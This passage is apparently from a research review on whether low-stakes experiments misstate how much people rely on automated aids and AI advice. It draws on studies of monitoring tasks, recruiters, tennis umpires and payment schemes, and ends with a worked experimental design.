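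Boredom is another reason to think low-stakes experiments overstate reliance. Camerer and Hogarth conclude that pay helps with clerical tasks so dull that people stop trying once their interest fades, and watching gauges for an hour is a similar task. They also point out that volunteers often enjoy mental effort, so money adds little to their motivation, but they warn against assuming the same of students who have to take part for course credit. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and if they cared less about the gauges than volunteers would have, their results overstate reliance by more than a volunteer study would.

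Experiments that add stakes may still underestimate the effect of stakes at work, because a session is too short for anyone to learn much. Camerer and Hogarth note that people who face a lasting change in incentives can take classes, seek advice or practise. A radiologist who fears missing tumours has years to learn which ones the software overlooks, while a participant with a 50-cent bonus has about twenty minutes. Camerer and Hogarth also cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Jenkins and others, which found that pay had smaller effects in simple laboratory tasks than in realistic simulations and field studies.

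In some workplaces, unlike in the flight task, people rely on automated aids too little. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana in which an AI working alone outperformed evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored its recommendations. In another study, managers overrode an algorithm to pursue their own aims, which made its predictions less valuable. These people had real jobs, but they may have relied too little on the aid because they wanted to stay in control or had other goals, so the studies do not show that higher stakes made them careful.

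### Reasons to expect less checking at work

The aid in the flight task erred on about 6 percent of events, and many aids in AI experiments err on a quarter or more. If an aid errs only once in 100,000 events, a miss has to matter about 6,000 times as much as a miss in the flight task to give the same reason to check. A crash surely matters that much more than a student's embarrassment, but a misfiled invoice may not. The net effect of low stakes and frequent failures therefore depends on the job. A laboratory result is more likely to overstate reliance for a radiologist whose software is often wrong than for a clerk whose software almost never is.

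That calculation assumes operators know how often the aid fails, which is hard to judge from a long run of correct output. Experimenters also tend to warn participants that the aid can be wrong, and in Kupfer's study of job applications, such a warning increased verification. An operator may have heard a similar warning during training and then seen nothing go wrong for a year.

Participants also know that someone is studying them. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people in experiments partly aim to please the experimenter or look good, and that they do so less when their choices cost them money. In one experiment they review, 31 percent of participants said they would buy a product, but only 9 percent did when the purchase was real. Someone who checks an aid to look conscientious in an experiment might likewise check less at work, where nobody is watching and they have other tasks to do.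 This is only an analogy, and the most relevant test in aviation found no significant difference between pilots who expected an evaluation and pilots who believed that nobody was recording them.

Participants in laboratory studies also often give up little by checking. The simulated flights took equally long whether or not a student looked at the gauges, whereas a radiologist who spends longer on one scan has less time for the next. Few experiments reproduce this time pressure, which adds to c, the amount a person gives up by checking.

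Laboratory participants who wrongly overrule the aid face no complaint. At work, a record of the disagreement can make it safer to agree, as it seemed to for the radiologists who read chest X-rays. Irlenbusch describes a 2022 experiment by Feier and others in which people judged decisions that had turned out badly. They were more lenient towards someone who had left the decision to a machine, but not towards someone who had left it to another person. Blame can also discourage reliance. In a study by Allen and Choudhury, experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice because, on Irlenbusch's account, they felt more accountable for the results of accepting bad advice. Ordinary experiments leave out blame both for overruling the aid and for following it, so they could either overstate or understate reliance.

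### Larger stakes, more effort and similar accuracy

All of these arguments assume that stakes have a large effect on errors. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with very large sums, but without an automated aid. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong. Some students could earn an ordinary bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the typical participant's monthly income.

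In one reflection question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Most people think of 10 shillings for the ball, but the answer is 5. In a probability question, students estimated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. The answer is about 8 percent, but people tend to guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is. In a card task, students chose which cards to turn over to test whether a rule was true. The probability and card tasks each had an abstract version and a more familiar one.

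| Task | Correct with the ordinary bonus | Correct with the very large bonus | Extra time with the very large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection questions | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Probability, in percentages | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Probability, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Card rule, numbers and colours | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Card rule, legal drinking age | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Only the improvement on the reflection questions was statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and that number swayed them just as much when the bonus was a hundred times larger. The sample was big enough for the 95 percent confidence intervals to rule out improvements of more than about 4 percentage points on the abstract versions and more than 14 to 18 points on the other questions.

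The students noticed the money. About two thirds could recall the exact bonus afterwards, and those offered the very large bonus spent 39 percent longer on their answers overall. But each additional minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of getting it right. Enke and colleagues think most students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that extra effort does not easily supply it.

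The researchers asked 68 people, most of them experimental economists, to predict this result. On average, they expected the very large bonus to improve performance by about 25 percent over the ordinary one. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, which is a reason for some suspicion of the intuition that operators will do much better because so much is at stake.

Camerer and Hogarth had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 from experiments with smaller sums, in which pay most often had no effect on average performance. Most experiments in the meta-analysis by Jenkins and others measured how much work people did, and pay usually increased it. Only six measured how well people did the work, and pay had weak effects in those.

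The two sources differ on how much small payments matter. Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing some performance pay changed results more often than multiplying an existing payment. Students in Nairobi took about as long with an ordinary bonus as with none, and slowed down only for the very large bonus. But the questions without a bonus always came first, so practice may have hidden some extra effort on the later ones. Neither source gives much reason to expect very large stakes to eliminate errors.

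### Which tasks respond to pay

The average effect of pay conceals large differences between tasks. Pay helps when people can do the task but are not trying hard enough. In a 1969 experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, people learned pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 3 and frogs, and then recalled the noun for each number. They were right 55 percent of the time when an answer was worth 5 cents and 18 percent when it was worth 1 cent. Their pupils also widened more for the 5-cent answers, a physical sign of effort.

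Pay does little to improve performance that is already good. In one experiment, people repeated strings of digits with a small change to each one. Higher pay widened their pupils but did not improve their answers, because they were already right 88 percent of the time. Pay also does little when people lack the necessary skill. Bidding with real money did not help participants find the best offer in a difficult company-takeover problem.

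The effect of pay is harder to classify when people use a mistaken strategy. People who overrode the 70-percent formula for predicting honours did worse when they were paid, and pay slowed people down in some puzzles that require an unexpected insight. But when people bet on which of two lights will come on, they tend to bet on each light in proportion to its odds, and higher pay moves them towards the better strategy of always choosing the likelier light. Pay may help here because people already know the better strategy but find it boring, whereas it cannot correct a mistake that they do not recognise.

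To catch an automation failure, a person has to look at the right information, understand it and act on it. Looking depends mostly on effort. Camerer and Hogarth cite a review by Bonner and others in which pay often improved performance on vigilance and detection tasks, such as spotting typing errors. Noticing a red gauge when the aid is silent is a similar task. A wrong instruction is more like the bat-and-ball question, because it supplies an answer that seems right but that a moment's thought or a glance at a gauge would disprove. Higher stakes should therefore improve performance more on the flight task than on most reasoning problems. On the reflection questions, though, students who could earn more than a month's income were still wrong about half the time.

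The joystick tracking task complicates this, because attaching stakes only to the gauges might improve monitoring at the expense of tracking. The risk of a crash would give a pilot a reason to care about both.

Catching other automation failures depends on knowledge. For example, only someone who understood the accounting rules could recognise the emissions errors. Teaching is sometimes a good substitute for pay. In an experiment that Camerer and Hogarth review, students kept their hands in painfully cold water for longer when they were paid to, and also when they had learned how to cope with pain.

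A person may also be too confident in the aid to doubt it, as many participants seemed to be when they asked an AI about films. A warning or immediate feedback may then do more than a larger penalty. Camerer and Hogarth expect pay and feedback to work best together, since it is hard to improve without learning about one's errors. Operators with much at stake often get no feedback, because nobody discovers most of the failures they miss.

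Stakes can also change a result without changing the typical participant much. According to Camerer and Hogarth, pay often reduces the variation between people, probably because fewer of them answer thoughtlessly. In the flight task, 23.1 percent of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions. If some of them had stopped trying, even a small stake might make them perform like the others, which would lower the average number of wrong instructions followed. A larger stake would then have little further effect. The published averages cannot show whether this is so.

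### People with something real to lose

Another approach is to study people whose decisions already matter to them. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, which provided a real test score to compare with each decision.

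Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was about 75 percent, about 85 percent or 100 percent accurate, and they knew how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and Dell'Acqua analysed the other 32.

Recruiters with the 85-percent AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75-percent AI. They also made worse judgments, although both groups did better than recruiters without an AI. The difference in judgment between these two groups was statistically significant on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but less certain for the decisions alone.

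The experiment suggests that professionals check a better aid less even with a wage, a bonus and a reputation with clients as incentives. This supports the worry that aids in laboratory studies fail so often that the studies can't show how much people rely on good ones. But all of the recruiters had the same pay scheme, so the experiment can't show how much they would have relied on the AI with more or less at stake. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive, but hasn't tested this. The recruiters' decisions also didn't affect whether any real applicant got a job.

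If professionals and students rely on an aid to different degrees, the cause could be either experience or stakes. Reliance has varied with experience, though not always in the same direction. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with an AI that was 75 percent accurate but worse with the more accurate ones, apparently because they were more willing to overrule any AI. In Mosier's experiment, however, more experienced airline pilots showed more automation bias.

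Professional tennis comes closer to a comparison of the same job with and without an added consequence. From March 2006, players at a growing number of tournaments could challenge a line call, and a stadium screen would show where the camera system Hawk-Eye placed the ball. Officials who made a mistake now risked an immediate public reversal. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised in November 2026) compared officials' first calls in 109 matches without these challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both sets.

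Umpires made their calls before they saw the system's verdict, so they could not follow it, but they could have become careless because it would correct them. Almog and colleagues found no sign of that. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the mistake rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that was not statistically significant. An abstract of the earlier version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported that umpires lowered their overall mistake rate. Anyone who cites this research as proof that public scrutiny improves accuracy is therefore relying on a result that the revision weakened.

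The kind of mistake officials made changed more clearly. When a ball landed out by less than 20 millimetres, they wrongly called it in 8.6 percentage points more often than before. When it landed in by less than 20 millimetres, they wrongly called it out 4.1 points less often. Officials seem to have avoided the mistake that would cause them more trouble, likely because of the rules. Overturning an "in" call usually settles who won the point, but after an overturned "out" call, which has already stopped play, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and that can start another argument. Within a match, officials also became more likely to call close balls in after a review had overturned an "out" call.

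Real consequences may make people prefer one error to another, as the fear of blame can make someone prefer to agree with an aid. These results are therefore a reason to doubt that consequences simply make people more careful. But when Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they could observe both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. Review also brought publicity, correction and a chance to learn at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having more to lose. The shift appeared weaker from the quarter-finals onwards, where a call matters more, but organisers also choose better officials for those matches.

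Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Albright in which a recommendation to be lenient influenced judges' bail decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk was the same. This fits the idea that a recommendation protects the judge's reputation if the decision goes wrong. Volunteers who judge imaginary defendants have no reputation to protect, so an experiment with them could understate how much judges rely on such recommendations.

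Failures of an aid when people have a lot at stake are harder to study because they are rare. One happened at Wimbledon in July 2025, the first year that an electronic system replaced the tournament's line judges. AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025) reports that someone had accidentally switched the system off for three points on Centre Court. When Sonay Kartal hit a ball long, the system made no call. According to The Spectator's *Does AI belong on the tennis court?* (2025), her opponent and people watching the replay could see that the ball was well out, but the umpire ordered the players to replay the point. The umpire seems to have relied on the system even when it made no call, despite having a strong reason to get the decision right. But the umpire may have noticed the problem and felt bound by a procedure, and a single incident can't be used to estimate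 how often high stakes prevent such errors.

### Whether stakes change which design comes out better

Designers often use experiments to choose between two aids, or between two ways of presenting the same advice. For that purpose, it may not matter if participants rely on both designs more or less than operators would, as long as the better design in the laboratory is also the better one at work.

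The checking rule shows how the order could change. Take two aids that err as often as those in Dell'Acqua's experiment, 15 and 25 percent of the time. Suppose that a check costs 1.25 pence and reveals 80 percent of errors. Checking the weaker aid is then worthwhile once a miss costs more than 6.25 pence, and checking the better aid once it costs more than about 10.4 pence. If people check whenever it is worthwhile, the share of decisions that end up wrong is as follows:

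| Cost of a miss | Better aid | Weaker aid |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.25 pence | 15% (no checks) | 25% (no checks) |
| Between 6.25 and 10.4 pence | 15% (no checks) | 5% (checks) |
| Above 10.4 pence | 3% (checks) | 5% (checks) |

The better aid gives better results when stakes are low or high, but the weaker one does when stakes are in the middle range. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have been in that range. If so, an employer could reverse the result by either raising the bonus or removing it. Real people differ in how they value their time, so the changes would be more gradual than in the table, but a ranking of the aids at one level of stakes still might not hold at another.

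In experiments that varied both the stakes and the design, differences between designs often shrank as the stakes rose, but their order seldom changed. The bond-rating aid helped auditors less when they could win a prize. In the virtual reality task, the difference in checking between the two kinds of aid was smaller at 70 metres but still present. Jain's participants judged more sentences correctly with selected evidence than when working alone, whether or not they could earn a bonus. In Greiner's price task, however, mentioning human experts no longer increased reliance on the first estimate once pay depended on individual accuracy.

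The film questions show that the answer can depend on what researchers measure. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected stakes to have less effect on people's willingness to leave a question unanswered if they had an AI. Once they displayed the payment rule beside every question, stakes increased the number of unanswered questions by a similar amount with and without the AI, so the difference between the two conditions stayed about the same. In an earlier experiment in the series, however, stakes made people without the AI more confident but had no such effect on people with it. The difference in confidence between the two conditions would therefore have depended on the stakes.

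Most of these experiments were too small to show whether low-stakes studies overstate or understate reliance. If higher stakes halved the difference between two designs, researchers would need about eight times as many people in each group to detect that change as reliably as the original difference. Stakes may therefore have altered a comparison substantially even when researchers report that they had no significant effect on it.

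The order can also depend on how much harm each kind of error does, even if people behave the same way. After Hawk-Eye's corrections, 4.10 wrong "in" calls and 4.92 wrong "out" calls still stood per 100 close balls. If officials had kept calling as they did before review was introduced, the same rate of correction would have left about 3.7 and 6.5. The change in their calls was an improvement if both mistakes are equally bad, but harmful if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. Similarly, an experiment that counts a false alarm and a missed tumour as one error each could favour a design that a hospital should reject.

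### The direction of each distortion

| Feature of a low-stakes experiment | Likely effect on measured reliance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A missed failure costs the participant nothing | Overstates it | Moderate. Pay per decision and simulated heights increased checking or reduced overreliance, but bonuses for a whole session did not. |
| Participants have little reason to persist with a dull task | Overstates it | Moderate for vigilance tasks in general, weak for automated aids. |
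| Participants have no time to learn where the aid fails | Overstates it | Weak. Camerer and Hogarth offer it as a conjecture, and experience sometimes increases reliance. |
| The aid fails much more often than in real work | Understates it | Moderate. People check less as aids improve, as Dell'Acqua found with recruiters, but few experiments come near the failure rates of the best aids. |
| The experimenter warns that the aid can fail | Understates it | Weak to moderate. A warning increased verification of hiring advice, but warned students still followed most wrong instructions in the flight task. |
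| Participants know that someone is studying them | Understates it | Weak. The argument rests mainly on other kinds of choices. |
| Checking takes no time from other work | Understates it | Weak. The checking rule predicts it, but no experiment here isolated it. |
| Nobody blames participants for overruling the aid | Usually understates it | Moderate. Records and exemptions from blame increased agreement in some small experiments, but not with every adviser. |
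| Nobody blames participants for following a wrong aid | Overstates it | Weak to moderate. Accountability for accuracy reduced students' errors, but an expected interview made no detectable difference to pilots. |
| Participants lack the skill to recognise the failure | Little distortion from low stakes | Strong for reasoning problems, from Enke and colleagues, and moderate for AI advice. |

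## Choosing, checking and reporting stakes in an experiment

Researchers who study human decisions with AI usually report what they paid participants but seldom explain why. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers whose participants were online workers. Of these, 83 reported a base payment, 52 reported a bonus and 8 did not mention payment. One team paid a flat $2.50, while another paid $1, plus $5 to anyone who was right more than 65 percent of the time. These schemes give participants different reasons to check an AI's answer.

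Most researchers gave no reason for the amount they paid, though a few cited a minimum wage, a platform's advice or a pilot study. Only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results, and 5 discussed how the researchers explained the payment scheme to participants.

### A procedure and a template

Kaur and colleagues propose five steps:

1. State the purpose of the payment and the behaviour it should encourage.
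2. Set a fair base payment, using minimum wages, earlier studies and a pilot.
3. Decide whether to add a bonus, how large it should be, what it should reward and how performance converts into money.
4. Ask participants whether the payment seemed fair and motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

Their reporting template covers the first three steps. Researchers fill in the purpose, the hourly base rate and the reason for it, the largest possible bonus, the performance measure and the rule for converting it into money. They also report the average and median amount participants received.

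To show how the steps work, Kaur and colleagues applied them to a published study of trip planning that paid participants £8 an hour plus 20 pence per correct answer. They considered a larger reward for being right when the AI was wrong, which would discourage blind agreement. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how much people rely on AI without that incentive. Researchers who want to know whether people can catch errors when paid to do so might reasonably choose the larger reward.

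Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure leads to better experiments. For studies of reliance, the template should also record what a participant would earn by always agreeing with the aid and whether participants felt the stakes.

### Choosing the consequence

The consequence participants face should resemble the one in the work being studied. An expected interview suits a study of pilots, who may face an inquiry, while a deduction for each mistake suits a study of clerks whose pay depends on their error rate. A poor match can mislead, since the students who were held accountable for their speed in the flight task did not get better at catching the aid's errors.

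The size of the payment matters too. In *Experimental methods*, a 2026 critique of economists' customs, Gneezy describes an experiment in which people who earned a little for answering IQ questions did worse than people who earned nothing. A small payment may suggest that a task is unimportant. Very large rewards have also harmed performance in some tasks that require memory, creativity or dexterity. Comparing one small bonus with no bonus is therefore a weak test of stakes, and adding a second, larger bonus would make the result much easier to interpret.

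### What a participant could earn without checking

Researchers can calculate before a study how much its payments reward people for using the information on the screen. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes this calculation for two award-winning studies of charts. In the first study, participants used predicted arrival times to decide when to go to a bus stop. In one version, someone who ignored the predictions and always chose the best fixed time would earn $1.98 over 40 decisions, while someone who used the predictions perfectly would earn $2.05. Across three versions, looking at the chart added only 2 to 7 percent to a participant's pay. In the second study, which was about hiring a player for a fantasy sports team, it added 31 percent.

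Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting from every payment an amount that almost anyone would earn, so that more of the remaining payment depends on using the information. This baseline also matters when interpreting scores. A participant who ignored the bus predictions could still earn 90 to 96 percent of the best possible score, so one who reached 90 percent may have learned nothing from the chart.

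*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI advice. The baseline is what a person would earn by always following the AI or by always keeping their own answer, whichever is higher. The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between the two answers case by case. People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too seldom (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

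Suppose the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 60 of 100 disagreements. A participant who also follows it in 60, but chooses which 60 at random, has no reliance loss. If higher stakes only made this person more suspicious, they would follow the AI less often without getting better at spotting its errors.

Participants can't be blamed for missing the benchmark if they lack the information to find it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to have found biased decisions. Participants in only 10 of them had enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. In a study of stakes, participants would need to know how often the aid is wrong, what they lose by making an error and what their other tasks are worth.

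### Separating stakes from effort

If an experiment studies checking, each decision should carry its own payment. This need not be expensive. In one study that Kaur and colleagues quote, the researchers picked a single prediction at random and paid $1 if it was right. With 40 predictions, a correct one would be worth 2.5 cents on average, and the payment could not exceed a dollar per participant. However, people may not treat a one-in-40 chance of a dollar as they would a certain 2.5 cents.

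Researchers should vary pay, the cover story and accountability independently. Johnson changed the bonus and the cover story together, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered. In a crossed design, half of the participants face a penalty, and half of each group expect an interview. The researchers can then estimate the effect of each and see whether one matters less when the other is present.

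The design should also include people who do the same task without the aid. If a penalty reduces missed gauges equally with and without the aid, it has probably just made people watch more closely. A larger reduction with the aid suggests that people relied on it less.

But this comparison works only if unaided people sometimes fail. Skitka's unaided students missed almost none of the planted events, so a penalty could hardly have improved their performance. If a penalty had helped the aided students, it would have looked as if they relied less on the aid, even if the penalty had made everyone try harder. A pilot should check that the task is hard enough for unaided people to make mistakes.

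### Checking that participants felt the stakes

A manipulation check should establish whether participants understood the consequence, believed it would happen and cared about it. Understanding is the easiest to test. Holstein and colleagues asked people about the payment rule before the task and excluded anyone who failed twice. If one group's rule is harder to understand, excluding people who fail can leave the groups with different kinds of people. Explaining the rule again and keeping everyone in the study is safer.

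A better time to test whether participants believed the stakes were real is after the task but before the researchers explain the study. Researchers can ask what participants thought would happen if they missed a gauge, and whether they expected to have to explain a miss to anyone. Scales for feelings need enough range that most participants don't choose the highest rating. A rating of importance out of 5, for example, is useless if nearly everyone chooses 5. Participants with nothing at stake should answer the same questions.

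Researchers should measure how much participants feel is at stake at both the start and the end of an experiment, because participants' fear of a virtual drop faded within half an hour. Asking at the start may remind people of the stakes, so only a randomly chosen half of participants should answer the question at that point. Asking how often participants think the aid is wrong also helps, because a threat may change that estimate.

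If both groups feel that the same amount is at stake, finding no difference in their errors is little evidence about the effect of stakes. Comparing the participants who happened to feel more at risk with the rest does not solve this problem, because it gives only a correlation, as it did with the airline pilots.

### Harm and deception

Researchers cannot let anyone be injured because a participant missed a gauge reading, so the acceptable losses are small amounts of money, time or dignity that participants have agreed to risk. Some researchers have made the stakes seem higher or lower by misleading participants. Johnson told participants that their bonus depended on accuracy but paid everyone in full, and Mosier and colleagues told pilots that the data-collection computer had broken down.

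Most economics journals would reject a paper that involved such deception. Gneezy gives three reasons for this norm: lying to participants is wrong, people who suspect a trick may not respond to the payments as intended, and one researcher's lie may make participants distrust the next researcher. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, tested the third by deceiving some participants, telling them so and inviting them to a later study. The deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved.

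Psychologists reply that deception is less common than it used to be, that participants rarely resent it, that suspicion barely affects results and that some behaviour can't be studied without it. People who know that an experiment is about conformity, for example, may deliberately avoid conforming. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, adds that ethics boards now examine deceptive procedures rigorously.

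Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, checked the first three claims against published evidence. Deception had declined since the 1970s, but 63 of the 117 studies in one leading social psychology journal in 2002 still used it. The evidence on resentment was mixed. Suspicion affected results. In 10 of 14 conformity experiments, suspicious participants conformed less than the others, and they did not conform more in any of the 14. A vague warning that experiments may involve deception usually made little difference, but a specific tip-off often changed behaviour.

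They also describe a study in which a member of a mock jury had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five other jurors said afterwards that they had wondered whether it was genuine, and two looked for hidden observers while they helped.

The psychologists' best argument for deception is that some behaviour disappears when people know what the researcher is studying. This has little force for experiments on stakes, because the researcher can actually deduct 50 pence or hold an interview. Suspicion is also unusually damaging in these experiments, since a participant who doubts the penalty has nothing at stake. Researchers can also plant a failure without lying, by telling participants that the aid will sometimes be wrong but not when. Hertwig and Ortmann find wide agreement that withholding such details is not deception.

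Gneezy would keep the strict rule against deception in economists' physical laboratories but relax it online, where participants can't tell which discipline is running a study. Online researchers could mislead participants by omission but not tell them falsehoods. The American Psychological Association requires researchers to explain any deception and let participants withdraw their data. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that someone who leaves an online study by closing the browser may get neither the explanation nor the chance to withdraw their data. This is a reason to be stricter online, at least about false statements.

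### A worked design

The following design applies these rules to a monitoring task. For an hour, a participant uses a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while an automated aid monitors the gauges. A gauge goes into the red 100 times, for ten seconds each time. The aid names the right button 88 times, names the wrong one six times and stays silent six times. Participants know how often the aid errs but not when.

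A cover hides the gauges. Pressing a key reveals them for two seconds and hides the target, so the computer records every check and each check interrupts the tracking. Half of the participants face a penalty for errors. Half of those who face the penalty, and half of those who don't, expect an interview. The researchers run all four combinations with and without the aid, which makes eight groups.

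Everyone receives £5 for attending and 0.1 pence for each second on target, up to £3.60. A check therefore costs 0.2 pence. The table shows the payments with the aid, for someone whose tracking is perfect except during checks:

| | Flat pay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the gauges | £9 | £12, less 50p per error, but never below zero |
| Total if the participant follows the aid and never checks | £17.60 | £14.60 |
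| Total if the participant checks every instruction and looks every ten seconds | £16.69 | £19.69 |

A participant who checks everything checks instructions 94 times and looks at the gauges 360 times, which costs 91 pence in total. With the penalty, this prevents 12 errors worth £6, so the participant earns 35 percent more than one who never checks. With flat pay, checking only loses money. The flat payment of £9 equals the penalty group's gauge payment after six errors. Skitka's aided students averaged 6.4 errors on the same number of planted failures, so the two groups should earn similar amounts on average. The unaided groups will probably make more errors, so a pilot would set their flat payment.

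In the interview, a researcher goes through the recording with the participant for ten minutes and asks how they made their decisions. The questions cover the aid's instructions that the participant followed, those they overruled, and periods when the aid was silent, so participants can't avoid questions by agreeing with the aid. The researchers tell participants this before they start, but don't tell them what the interviewer would prefer. They carry out every interview they announce. The other participants spend the ten minutes on a questionnaire, and the researchers tell them truthfully that nobody will ask them to justify their results.

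The main measures are checks after an instruction, checks while the aid is silent, omission errors, commission errors and time on target. The researchers also count correct instructions that participants overruled, since a penalty could make people distrust good advice. The questions described above measure felt stakes and the perceived error rate.

| Explanation | Effect of the penalty | Effect of the interview | Time on target | Groups without the aid |
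|---|---|---|---|---|
| People weigh effort against loss | More checks, fewer errors | The same, but smaller if the penalty already applies | Falls slightly | Improve less than the aided groups |
| Tracking takes up their attention | Little change, although felt stakes rise | Little change, although felt stakes rise | Little change | Little change |
| Stakes make people try harder at everything | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Rises | Improve as much as the aided groups |
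| People agree with the aid to avoid blame | Little change | Fewer instructions overruled, right or wrong | Little change | Little change |
| Participants did not feel the stakes | No change in errors or felt stakes | No change in errors or felt stakes | No change | No change |

More than one explanation may be partly true, and some results would fit none of them. If checks rose but errors didn't fall, for example, people would be uncovering the gauges without taking in what they showed. If participants with flat pay and no interview checked often, they would be giving up money to do so, perhaps out of pride or because the experimenter had asked them to watch the gauges.

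The number of participants needed depends on which effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose errors of each kind vary as much as omission errors did in Skitka's crew experiment, with a standard deviation of 1.81. The researchers would need about 26 people in each of the four aided groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a penalty that prevents one error in six. They would need about 103 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an equally large difference between the penalty's effect with an interview and its effect without one.
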